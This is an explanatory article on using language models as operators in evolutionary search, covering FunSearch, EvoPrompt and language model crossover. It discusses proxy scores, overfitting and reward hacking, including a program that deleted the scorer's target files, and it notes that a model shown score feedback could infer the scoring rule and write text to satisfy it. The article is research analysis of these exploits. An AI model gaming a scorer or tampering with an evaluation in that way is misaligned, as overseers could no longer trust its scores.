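# Language models as mutation and crossover operators in evolutionary search, and the exploitation of proxy scores

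## How evolutionary search uses a language model to edit text

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods modelled on biological evolution. A program keeps a set of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and carries the better ones forward. Engineers have long used it to design lenses, robot controllers and computer code. Since 2022 researchers have increasingly used a large language model, a neural network that continues text, to make the alterations. The candidates are then texts, such as programs, formulas, answers or instructions for other models. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, sort 152 papers by the language model's role. In some papers the model is the whole optimiser and proposes solutions from a record of earlier attempts, while in others it is one component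 of a search controlled by an ordinary algorithm.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose that a newspaper wants a one-sentence summary of an article. The article reports that a town council closed a bridge on Monday after an inspection found cracks in its piers, that repairs will take weeks, and that buses will take another route. The *scorer* is the program, test set or model that gives each candidate a number. Here it holds a list of ten words (council, bridge, closed, Monday, inspection, cracks, piers, repairs, weeks, buses) and counts how many of them occur in a summary. The search starts from a population of four:

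- "The council closed the bridge on Monday." (4 points)
- "An inspection found cracks in the bridge." (3 points)
- "The old bridge has closed." (2 points)
- "Buses will take another route." (1 point)

*Selection* is the rule that uses scores to decide which candidates become parents or are returned at the end. In this example, it picks the top two as parents. The *operator* then makes new candidates, called offspring, from the parents. *Mutation* changes one parent, and here it produces "The council closed the bridge on Monday for repairs", which scores 5. *Crossover* combines two or more parents, and here it produces "The council closed the bridge on Monday after an inspection found cracks", which scores 6. The program pools these offspring with the four older summaries, keeps the best four (6, 5, 4 and 3 points) and starts the next round. When the budget runs out, the program returns the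 highest-scoring summary.

Old and new summaries compete in one pool, so the search always keeps the best one found so far. Keeping the best-scoring candidates, whatever generation they come from, is called *elitism*. Many systems also keep an *archive*, which stores candidates sorted by some feature other than the score. An archive for the newspaper might hold the best summary of each length, so that a good short one survives even when longer ones score higher.

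The word count is a *proxy*, a score used in place of a quality that people want but cannot measure directly. The newspaper wants readers to learn what happened. But the string "council bridge closed Monday inspection cracks piers repairs weeks buses" scores all ten points without being a sentence. "The council closed the bridge on Monday after an inspection of buses found cracks in its piers, and repairs will take weeks" also scores ten and reads well, but it gets the inspection wrong. Both are *exploits*, candidates that score high because of a flaw in the scorer rather than because they do the task well. The second is harder to spot, because only someone who knows the article would notice the error. Elitism would preserve either one, since no candidate can score more than ten.

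### Exploits from random changes

*Reward hacking*, optimisation that raises the score through exploits, is much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of it from people who ran evolutionary searches. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored each on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed. Some added a somersault. Sims had to let that initial energy dissipate before he began to reward movement.

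GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. For a sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In a different experiment, the scorer compared a program's output with target files on disk. One candidate deleted the files, and because the scorer had nothing left to compare, it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the other candidates.

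Nothing in these searches could read the scorer's code or plan around it. Random changes produced a defective candidate, and selection multiplied it. Lehman and colleagues argue that this should be common because a loophole is often easier to reach than the behaviour the experimenter intended. Their collection can't be used to estimate how common it is, because they chose the best stories from 90 submissions. Although the scores looked excellent, the experimenters discovered the defects when they watched the creatures move and read the repaired programs.

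### Why random edits break text

Random changes work tolerably well on the length of a creature's limb, because almost any value still produces a creature. They work less well on text. Changing a random letter in "The council closed the bridge on Monday" usually produces a misspelling, and a program with a random bracket deleted will probably not run. Genetic programming, which evolves code, avoids syntax errors by treating a program as a tree and replacing a random branch with another randomly generated branch. The resulting program is valid but seldom useful, and an improvement is much less likely to be found when it needs several changes at once.

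In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) planted bugs in a short program that computes the parity of four bits (whether the number of ones is even or odd) and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. With five bugs, none of 100,000 random mutations did. They replaced random mutation with a "diff model", a language model trained on programmers' edits and the short messages describing them. Given a program and such a message, it writes an edit that a person might have made. Because the model has learned from many bug fixes, it can correct all five bugs in one edit, which random mutation could do only by chance.

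In the main experiment, the diff model mutated Python programs that build walking robots in a two-dimensional simulator called Sodarace. The search used MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive laid out as a grid. Each cell covers a range of heights, widths and masses, and holds the fastest robot found in that range. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, and a later stage trained the model further on what the search had found. Later systems mostly use a *frozen model*, whose weights do not change during the search, so improvements are stored only in the population and the prompt. Evolution strategies are a different method, which randomly perturbs a model's weights and favours the perturbations that score well.

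A language model adds its own bias to the search. To isolate this bias, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. They asked a model to mutate a small program, accepted any valid result, and repeated this 300 times for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. In 87% of these 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures. Most of its edits only swapped details, such as left for right, within a structure it had already used. Random branch replacement, from the same starting programs, reached about 143 structures. The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. An instruction for "exploratory modifications" produced about 140 structures, while one for "a small mutation" produced fewer than two on average. The choice of model also mattered, but that test had only one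 chain per model and prompt.

These findings all come from one small artificial programming language, and Gurkan and colleagues examined the form of the programs but not what they did. The findings are still relevant to exploits, because selection can only choose among candidates that the operator produces. A model that strongly tends to write ordinary sentences may never produce the bare list of ten words, so selection could not find it, but that tendency would not exclude the fluent sentence about inspecting buses.

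### Parents in a prompt

A diff model needs special training. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, showed that an ordinary language model will do, and without an instruction to combine anything. Their definition of the operator is general. Let $X$ be a set of parents and $g$ a procedure, usually with some randomness in it, that returns a child:

$$x \sim g(X)$$

If $X$ has one member, $g$ is a mutation operator; if it has more, $g$ is a crossover operator. In language model crossover the procedure has three parts:

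$$\mathrm{LMX}(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\psi\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\phi([x_1,\dots,x_k]))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the parents one below another, the language model continues the text, and $\psi$ splits the continuation into children and discards any that are not valid candidates. This works because language models continue patterns, so after several lines of one kind, the most likely next line is another of the same kind.

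One of their tasks was to find a formula that fits a set of measurements. The prompt opened with the line "Below are 10 expressions that approximate the dataset" and then listed only seven, which left three for the model to supply. In one of the published prompts, these were among the seven parents:

```
sin(1.5*x1)*cos(0.5*x2)
...
1.5*exp(x1) + 5.0*cos(x1)
...
sin(2.1*x1)*cos(0.9*x2) + 6.5
```

The first line that the model added was `1.5*sin(2.1*x1)*cos(0.5*x2)*exp(x1) + 5.5`. The exponential and its factor 1.5 match one parent, the sine matches another, and the cosine matches a third, although the model had not been given an explanation of crossover.

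A language model's advantage over random recombination depends on how easily random changes break the candidates. Meyerson and colleagues compared the two on strings of ten zeros and ones, where every string is valid and the goal was to maximise the number of ones. Conventional crossover with random bit flips reached the perfect string in all 20 runs, and the language model did so in 16 of 20. Language models can also produce invalid offspring. When the same researchers evolved Sodarace robots, about 30% of the programs from their largest model, which had six billion parameters, produced a valid robot. That model is tiny by current standards, and they found that larger models generally did better.

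Their experiment on sentences is the most informative about exploits. The task was to make a gloomy quotation more positive while changing it as little as possible. A sentence's score was the probability of "positive" assigned by a classifier, a small model trained to sort text by mood. The archive had 30 cells, arranged by distance from the original quotation according to a second model that compares meanings, and each cell kept its highest-scoring sentence. To make offspring, the program drew three sentences from the archive, put them in a prompt in random order and had a language model with 1.4 billion parameters continue the text. Each run scored 2,500 sentences. A control generated the same number from the three starting quotations alone, with no selected parents. This is close to *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates independently and keeps the highest-scoring one.

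Over ten runs for each quotation, the evolved archives had higher total scores than the control's (p < 0.00001 for all three quotations). This shows that evolution raised the scores, but not that it made the sentences more positive, because the comparison used the same classifier as the selection. Testing that requires an *independent check*, a measure of quality that played no part in selection. The simplest one here is to read the sentences.

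Gore Vidal's "Whenever a friend succeeds, a little something in me dies" starts with a sentiment score of 0.389. One of its evolved descendants, "When a friend succeeds, I die a little", scores 0.892 with the same meaning. A line by Homer Simpson about failing miserably starts at 0.021, and the search eventually produces "Kids, you're the best. You're the best, the best. The best.", which scores 0.987 but is far from the original. Other results are real successes: "When a friend succeeds, a little thing in me lives" scores 0.948 and does reverse the thought. Meyerson and colleagues do not use the word "exploit", but "I die a little" fits the definition, and the model that wrote it had received no scores. They report repetitive and incoherent output at some distance from the original, and suggest better sentiment models or a penalty for incoherence. The lists of results come from single representative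 runs, so they can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur.

### How much the operator learns about the score

The prompt for crossover can carry more than the parents. Four levels of information about the score are in use, here with the newspaper's two best summaries as parents:

| Level | What the prompt contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parents only | The two summaries, in random order |
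| 2 | Parents in order of score | The inspection summary first, the council summary last |
| 3 | Parents with their scores | The same summaries, marked 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Parents with written feedback on failures | The council summary, with a note that "inspection" and "cracks" are missing |

An operator at level 1 or 2 is a *score-blind operator*, meaning its prompt contains no scores, even though the search uses scores to select the parents. EvoPrompt, which evolves instructions for language models, shows the model parent prompts without their scores. FunSearch, which evolves programs for mathematical problems, sorts the programs in its prompt by score but omits the scores themselves.

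Changing the order of the parents in a prompt is enough to affect the children a model generates. Meyerson and colleagues gave a model the same random ten-bit strings, sorted by either rising or falling number of ones, and collected ten children in each of 100 repetitions. Children with six or more ones came more often from the rising lists, and children with five or fewer came more often from the falling lists. The model continued the trend even though nothing in the prompt referred to a score.

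Including scores or feedback in the prompt makes a different kind of exploit possible, in which the model infers the scoring rule and writes text to satisfy it. A note that lists missing words nearly reveals the newspaper's rule, so a capable model could write the ten-word list, or a fluent sentence containing all ten words, at the next step. With scores alone, the model would have to work out the rule by comparing summaries. At levels 1 and 2, the prompt gives the model very little from which to infer the rule, so an exploit has to arise in some other way, such as through a chance variation or a habit of the model's that the scorer happens to favour.

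However, selection uses the score at every level, and its results return to the prompt through the parents. In another test with bit strings, parents close to the all-ones string produced children that were also closer to it, while parents close to all zeros produced children farther from it. The search depends on this inheritance, which also applies to exploits. Once "I die a little" has taken a cell in the archive, it can serve as a parent, and a model that continues the pattern will write more sentences like it. The mathematics of selection describes how fast such candidates spread, whether or not the model has any information about a score.

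## FunSearch: the model sees ranked programs but no scores

FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", is a Google DeepMind system that evolves short Python functions. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to find a larger solution to an open problem in pure mathematics than any previously known, and some good rules for packing items into bins. Their operator was Codey, a frozen model built on Google's PaLM 2 and tuned on code. It worked at level 2 of the four levels of score information, with two ranked parents but no scores in each prompt. In May 2025 DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which Dash (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, calls the spiritual successor of FunSearch. FunSearch is still worth a close look because it paired the same operator with two very different kinds of scorer.

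### A fixed program with one open function

The mathematical problem is to find the largest cap set for each vector length $n$. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector. Vectors are added entry by entry modulo 3, so 1 + 2 gives 0. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three possible values each, so a group of cards that contains no valid "set" is a cap set with $n = 4$. For $n = 2$, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, but adding (2,2) would spoil it because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to zero. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to $n = 6$.

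FunSearch asks the model to write one function, `priority`, rather than a list of vectors. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, a skeleton that builds a cap set step by step and is the same for every candidate. `priority` takes a vector and returns a number. The skeleton computes the priority of every vector, adds the vector with the highest priority to the set, removes all vectors that would now complete a zero-sum triple, and repeats this until no vectors remain. The scorer counts the vectors in the finished set.

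The search starts from a function that returns 0 for every vector. The skeleton breaks ties in lexicographic order, so it collects exactly the vectors that contain no 2. There are $2^n$ of these in $n$ dimensions, or 4 in two dimensions and 256 in eight.

### Islands, clusters and the sampling rule

FunSearch keeps its programs on ten islands, separate populations that all begin with the same function. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. The programs the model generates from that prompt join the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a single program, the best one from a randomly chosen surviving island.

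This is elitism applied to whole populations. On average, the leading island supplies the program that restarts one of the five islands. A program that nothing overtakes will therefore be the best program on about two islands after the first reset and four after the second, whether it leads on merit or through an exploit.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters by their signature, the list of their scores on each test input. If the inputs were dimensions 3, 4 and 5, the starting function would have the signature (8, 16, 32), and so would any other function that produced sets of those sizes, however different its code. FunSearch draws a cluster first and then a program inside it. A cluster with a thousand near-copies is therefore no more likely to be drawn than an equally good cluster with one program.

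The probability of drawing cluster $i$ is

$$P_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},\qquad T=T_0\left(1-\frac{q \bmod N}{N}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's overall score, for instance the mean over the inputs, and $q$ is the number of programs on the island. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. It starts at $T_0 = 0.1$, falls towards zero as the island fills, and jumps back to 0.1 after every $N = 30{,}000$ programs.

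How strongly this rule favors high-scoring clusters depends on the units of the score. If the formula uses raw cap set sizes, one extra vector multiplies a cluster's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, even at the highest temperature. For bin packing, the score is the negative of the number of bins. If the overall score is the mean over twenty training lists, saving one bin on one list raises it by 0.05, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.65 at the same temperature.

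Inside the chosen cluster, FunSearch favours shorter programs. With $\ell_i$ as the length of program $i$ in characters, again with a minus sign, the published rule is

$$\Pr(i)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde\ell_i}{T_{\text{program}}}\right),\qquad \tilde\ell_i=\frac{\ell_i-\min_j \ell_j}{\max_j \ell_j+10^{-6}}$$

with $T_{\text{program}} = 1$. The formula as printed seems to contain a slip. All the $\ell$ values are negative, so the denominator is negative too, and longer programs would come out ahead. Dividing by the absolute value gives the preference that the researchers describe.

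### What the prompt reveals

FunSearch renames the lower-scoring parent `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`, then appends the header of a third function and leaves its body empty. In miniature, the prompt published by Romera-Paredes and colleagues has this form:

```
"""Finds large cap sets."""

def priority_v0(element, n):
    """Returns the priority of `element`."""
    [code of the lower-scoring parent]

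def priority_v1(element, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v0`."""
    [code of the higher-scoring parent]

def priority_v2(element, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v1`."""
```

The model continues the prompt from its last line, so it writes the body of `priority_v2`. The prompt indicates that the aim is a large cap set, that the second parent scored better than the first, and that the next function should be better still. It does not include either parent's score, the gap between them, or the best score so far. It also leaves out the scorer, because FunSearch removes every function before `priority_v0`, which in the cap set program includes the code that builds the set and the code that counts it.

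Even the ranking can be wrong, because two clusters with different signatures can have the same mean score, and the prompt would still label one program an improved version of the other.

Meyerson and colleagues found, with sorted bit strings, that order alone can change what a model writes. It is unknown how much the ranking contributes to FunSearch. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports a test with only one parent in the prompt, but no experiment shuffles the parents or deletes the words "improved version". Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model makes much use of context about the problem. They regard the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

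The model writes four continuations for each prompt. About 140 evaluators run them in a sandbox that blocks internet access and stops any program that exceeds the time or memory limit (30 seconds and 2 gigabytes for cap sets). FunSearch also rejects a function that calls an earlier version, such as `priority_v1`, when the finished program should run without earlier versions.

The choice of parent programs matters a great deal, even though the prompts don't include their scores. The researchers tested this on admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The target was a set of 3,003 vectors, and each search generated up to about 2.5 million programs. FunSearch found the complete set in two of five runs, and in one of five when each prompt contained only one parent. A control that kept prompting the model with the starting function and took the best program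 at the end, which amounts to best-of-n, never found the complete set. Neither did the version without islands, nor the version without a skeleton, in which the model had to write code that lists all the vectors in order. Random edits, which the researchers had tuned by hand using their knowledge of good solutions, produced sets that were at least 240 vectors short even after more than 50 million programs.

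### Cap sets: an exact check

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size. In dimensions three to seven, its best sets only matched the largest known. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report using on the order of a million samples from the model for the results in the paper, but give no separate figure for cap sets.

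A score of 512 here proves that a cap set of that size exists, though not that it is the largest possible. A short program can confirm this by checking, for each of the set's 130,816 pairs of vectors, that the one vector that would complete a zero-sum triple is not in the set. The people who pose the problem want a large cap set, and the scorer measures its size directly, so the score is not a proxy.

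An exploit would therefore need a fault in the code around the measure. In the simplified scorer printed in the paper, a function tests the finished set and returns no score if the test fails. The full version in the supplement omits this test because the skeleton cannot add a vector that it has already ruled out. The evolved function runs in the same sandboxed program as the counting code, so it could conceivably interfere with that code, like the file-deleting candidate that Lehman and colleagues describe. But the model would have to produce such a function without having seen the scorer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report nothing of the kind, and anyone who checked the 512 vectors would detect a false record.

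The researchers also read the winning program and noticed that it gives certain vectors a different priority when the entries in mirrored positions are equal. From this they worked out an explicit description of the cap set as four groups of 128 vectors each. Parts of the set resemble the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions.

On one occasion they added a proxy to an exact scorer. FunSearch had found a function that produced a complete admissible set of 792 vectors in twelve dimensions, and they wanted a version that was easier to understand. They continued the search with a new score,

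$$s(A)=|A|-10^{-6}\,s_I(A)$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the set and $s_I(A)$ counts the vectors left out of it despite having a higher priority than some vector inside. A low count was their stand-in for a clear program. Twelve dimensions contain only 531,441 vectors, so the penalty always stays below 1, the value of a single vector in the set. However well a program did on the proxy, it could not make up for the loss of one vector, and the proxy could only decide between sets of equal size.

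The resulting program was longer, but its regularities were easier to see. They revealed a symmetry, and the researchers then restricted the search to sets that have it. This raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity, which describes how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The best known upper bound was 2.756. Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, calls the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted and its contribution to mathematics not unusually great in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. He accepts that it found larger solutions than were known before.

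### Bin packing: a score on sample lists

The second problem is to pack items of various sizes into as few bins of fixed size as possible. In the online version, each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. The two usual rules are first fit, which takes the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which takes the bin with the least room among those that can hold the item. The FunSearch skeleton passes each item to an open function called `heuristic`, which gives every bin a number. The skeleton then puts the item in the bin with the highest number. The search began with best fit.

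This scorer is also exact on a single list of items, because it checks that the packing is valid and counts the bins. But people want a rule that will pack future lists well, and the score on the twenty training lists is a proxy for that.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested whether the rules transferred to new data. They evolved the rules on 20 lists of 120 items each, with item sizes drawn uniformly between 20 and 100 and bins that hold 150. They chose the best rule on 20 other lists of 250 items each, then tested it on four previously unused datasets from the OR-Library, a public collection of benchmark problems. A separate search used item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that fits many real scheduling problems, with five lists of 5,000 items for training and five more for validation. The table gives the bins used in excess of a lower bound on the best packing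 when all items are known in advance.

| Test set | Lists × items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 20 × 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 20 × 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 20 × 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 20 × 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5 × 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 5 × 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
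| Weibull 100k | 1 × 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The success was also repeatable. In ten separate Weibull runs, every rule beat both standard rules on the lists of 10,000 items, with an average excess of 0.44%. There is also no sign that the rules had merely adapted to the length of the training lists, since the advantage over best fit on the OR datasets is smallest at 120 items, the training length, and grows as the lists get longer.

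These tests vary the number of items but draw their sizes only from the distribution each rule was trained on. The best rule for the OR datasets shows why the distribution matters. It gives a bin the value 4 if the item would leave a gap of at most 2, and lower values for somewhat larger gaps, down to 0.9 for a gap of 8 or 9. The values then rise again, and every gap above 21 gets 0.99. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 79 left and another is empty. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 19, which is too small for any later item because the smallest has size 20. The evolved rule gives that bin 0.98 and the empty one 0.99, so it opens the empty one.

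This works well for items between 20 and 100, but if items can be as small as 5, the rule needlessly avoids leaving a usable gap of 19. Whether that counts as an exploit depends on the goal the score was a proxy for. The rule does the task well if the user wants to pack more items of the same kind, but if the goal was a better rule for bin packing in general, part of its score comes from the range of item sizes in the sample.

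A clearer exploit would be a rule that recognised the training lists or depended on their length. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report neither, but they did guard against dependence on length. The Weibull rules were trained on lists of 5,000 items and had to work on lists of 10,000, so the researchers excluded any function that explicitly used the number of bins. They do not say whether the search had produced such functions or whether they ruled them out beforehand.

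The published pseudocode also allows a different exploit. It keeps any program that passes at least one test input and computes the overall score only from the inputs that program passed. If that score is a mean, a rule that crashed on the lists needing the most bins would score higher than one that packed every list. The paper's main text describes a stricter policy of discarding programs that fail, and there is no report of this exploit occurring.

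The best Weibull rule is harder to understand from its code. Its last step subtracts the previous bin's value in the array from each bin's value, and the FunSearch paper doesn't explain why this would improve the packing. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) notes that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had examined why rules of this kind beat the standard ones.

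Other researchers have since tested the rules on more varied data. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) ran three FunSearch rules on a large set of benchmarks, along with other evolved and hand-designed rules. Two of the three had been trained on lists like those in OR1, and one on Weibull lists. According to *An In-depth Study*, a 2025 benchmarking study found that many such evolved rules overfit and that they generalise poorly beyond narrow clusters of instances. The original test sets could not have exposed this weakness because they had the same item sizes as the training lists.

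## EvoPrompt: combining prompts that are scored on a small test set

FunSearch scored its bin-packing rules on twenty lists of items, and the best rule depended partly on the item sizes in those lists. EvoPrompt has the same problem with instructions written in ordinary language. It evolves the instruction that a language model receives before each question of a task, and scores it by the model's answers to between 50 and 200 sample questions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EvoPrompt in *Connecting Large Language Models with Evolutionary Algorithms Yields Powerful Prompt Optimizers*, in two versions, each modelled on an older algorithm.

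EvoPrompt uses frozen language models in two roles. The operator, GPT-3.5, writes new candidate prompts. The task model, which is either GPT-3.5 or Alpaca-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, answers the questions. The operator's own prompt is called a template here to distinguish it from the candidates. The search starts with ten prompts, some written by people and some paraphrased by a model, and runs for ten generations.

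### The genetic algorithm

In the first version, EvoPrompt scores all ten prompts on the sample questions, known as the development set, and then draws two parents by "roulette wheel". If $s_i$ is the score of prompt $i$, its chance of selection is

$$P_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j}$$

Choosing parents in proportion to their scores favours the best prompts much less than FunSearch's exponential rule does. If nine prompts score 70% and one scores 77%, the best has a 10.9% chance on each draw and each of the others has 9.9%. Most of the selection happens after the operator has written ten children, when EvoPrompt pools them with the ten older prompts and keeps the best ten. When Guo and colleagues chose parents at random instead, accuracy on SST-5, a task of sorting film reviews into five grades, fell only slightly, from 49.91% to 48.67%.

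The operator follows a template to "generate a better prompt" in two steps, first crossing the two parents and then mutating the result. The conference poster by Guo and colleagues gives an example from a task in which the model labels text as positive or negative. The first parent describes the model as a categorizer whose "mission is to ascertain the sentiment of the provided text", either favourable or unfavourable. The second begins "Assign a sentiment label to the given sentence from ['negative', 'positive']" and limits the output to the label.

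After the first step, the new prompt has the first parent's "mission" and the second parent's list of labels. The mutation then rewords it as "Determine the sentiment of the given sentence and assign a label from ['negative', 'positive']". This version no longer includes the request to return only the label. That could lower the score if the task model began to add explanations, but in the classification experiments the program puts one solved example per class before each question, which shows the model the expected answer format.

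### Differential evolution

The second version imitates an algorithm for lists of numbers. Differential evolution takes three candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$ and computes

$$y=a+F(b-c)$$

where $F$ scales the difference. It then mixes the entries of $y$ with those of a fourth candidate, the base, and replaces the base if the mixture scores higher. One variant always uses the best candidate found so far as $a$, and EvoPrompt follows that variant.

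Subtraction has no exact meaning for sentences, so the template replaces it with four steps. The operator finds the parts where two randomly drawn prompts differ, mutates only those parts, works them into the current best prompt, and crosses the result with the base prompt. The reasoning is that wording shared by two surviving prompts probably helps and should stay.

In the poster's example, one prompt asks the model to "categorize" a "tweet" and the other to "carry out sentiment analysis" on a "sentence". The operator changes "tweet" to "review" and "categorize" to "analyze". It puts these new parts into the current best prompt, which refers to sentences from product reviews, so that the prompt asks the model to analyse each review. It then combines the result with the base prompt, which opens "Here, you'll be given sentences from reviews about products". The child keeps that conversational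 opening without "sentences from", and takes the request to analyse each review from the previous step. Every prompt in the population serves as the base once per generation.

### What the templates reveal

The genetic template is at level 1 of the four levels of score information. It contains two parents without their scores, and the algorithm does not order them by score. From the phrase "a better prompt", the model can infer that quality matters, but not which parent is better.

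Differential evolution is a less obvious case because the current best prompt always appears in the same place, under the name "Prompt 3". But nothing marks it as the best, and a frozen model retains nothing from earlier calls, so it cannot learn what that place means. Guo and colleagues add a worked example to each template to show the procedure, and the examples on their poster contain no scores either.

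The choice of Prompt 3 still affects the children. On Subj, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is subjective or objective, accuracy fell from 75.55% to 69.82% when Prompt 3 was a random member of the population instead of the current best prompt, and to 69.07% without any Prompt 3. On a text simplification task, the loss was only about 0.3 points. The template instructs the operator to keep Prompt 3 and replace selected parts, so its wording passes into the children.

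In the lecture slides *Synergies with Generative AI*, Tang and Miikkulainen (2026) write that the model in EvoPrompt generates candidates "based on performance feedback", but the genetic template reproduced on the same slide contains no such feedback.

### Results in 2023

The table gives Alpaca-7b's test accuracy, in per cent, on seven classification tasks. APE is an earlier method in which a language model writes many variations of an instruction and the program keeps the best.

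| Task | Hand-written | APE | EvoPrompt, genetic | EvoPrompt, differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 93.68 | 93.45 | 95.13 | 94.75 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 91.40 | 91.13 | 91.27 | 91.40 |
| MR (film reviews, 2 classes) | 88.75 | 89.98 | 90.07 | 90.22 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 classes) | 42.90 | 46.32 | 49.91 | 49.89 |
| AG's News (topics) | 70.63 | 71.76 | 72.81 | 73.82 |
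| TREC (question types) | 50.60 | 58.73 | 64.00 | 63.73 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 49.75 | 64.18 | 70.55 | 75.55 |
| Average | 69.67 | 73.65 | 76.25 | 77.05 |

The averages for hand-written prompts and APE are recalculated from the rows, because the printed averages (71.07 and 73.80) do not match the rows. TREC and Subj account for three quarters of the gain from differential evolution. The hand-written prompt did no better than guessing on Subj, which left a lot of room for improvement. On customer reviews, the hand-written prompt already reached 91.40%, and evolution did not improve on it.

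Guo and colleagues also ran APO, which shows the model the questions it got wrong, so it works at level 4. On the four two-class tasks, differential evolution scored 0.2 to 5 points higher than APO. Withholding the errors therefore did not make the search less effective with 2023 models.

The other experiments used a dialogue summarisation task, the simplification task and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-3.5 averaged 71.49% with "Let's think step by step", 74.18% with the genetic version's prompts and 75.03% with the differential evolution version's prompts. These results come from a single run per task.

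### Accuracy on a sample

The user of a prompt wants high accuracy on all the inputs the model will meet. EvoPrompt measures accuracy on $n$ development examples instead:

$$\hat A(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[M(p,x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $M(p,x_i)$ is the task model's answer to question $x_i$ under prompt $p$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the examples are a random sample, $\hat A$ estimates the true accuracy $A$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points with the 200 examples used for classification and 6.1 with the 50 used for BIG-Bench Hard.

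Selection turns this noise into a bias, because prompts with luckily high scores are more likely to be selected. Among ten equally good prompts with independent errors, the highest score would overstate its prompt's quality by an average of 4.7 points with 200 examples and 9.4 points with 50. The real bias should be smaller, since all the prompts are tested on the same questions and similar prompts tend to produce the same mistakes. But EvoPrompt scores each prompt only once, always on the same examples, and keeps that score for as long as the prompt survives, so an inflated score is not corrected and the prompt stays until others outscore it.

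This is *overfitting*, which differs from exploiting a flaw in how the scorer marks answers. If, by chance, every review in the development set that mentions jokes is positive, a prompt with an instruction to treat jokes as praise will score well there and worse on new reviews, even though the scorer marked every answer correctly. If the scorer instead accepts any answer containing the right label, a prompt that makes the model reply "positive or negative" to every review will score 100% on both the development set and new reviews. Testing on new reviews can therefore reveal overfitting, but detecting the scoring flaw requires a different scorer or someone who reads the answers.

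For the classification tasks, Guo and colleagues report accuracy on separate test sets of 500 to 7,600 examples, so overfitting cannot explain the gains in the table. They plot development scores for each generation but do not compare them with the test scores, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown.

The check on BIG-Bench Hard is weaker because EvoPrompt took its development questions from the test set. Those questions also appear to have counted in the final result. Most of the tasks have 250 questions, and the reported score on a task about the order of adjectives, 81.20%, is exactly 203 out of 250. That score would be impossible if the 50 development questions had been removed, leaving 200. If the development questions make up a fifth of the test, a ten-point gain on them alone would raise the reported score by two points. The average gain from differential evolution was about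 3.5 points.

For summaries, EvoPrompt used ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. It used ROUGE both to select prompts and for the final test, on different dialogues. Overfitting to the development dialogues therefore doesn't explain the reported improvement, but the higher scores could mean either that the summaries were better or only that they shared more words with the references.

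### The gap in later studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much of a prompt's gain carries over to new examples. They used optimisers other than EvoPrompt, so their figures indicate what can happen with small samples but do not estimate how much of EvoPrompt's gain carries over.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) most directly measures how much of the improvement carries over to new examples. Across 17 optimised prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation examples that guided the search but by only 5.2 points on test examples, about a third less. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the gain was almost the same on validation (2.9 points) and test (2.6). On the other benchmarks, it fell from 15.0 points on validation to 8.9 on test. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test.

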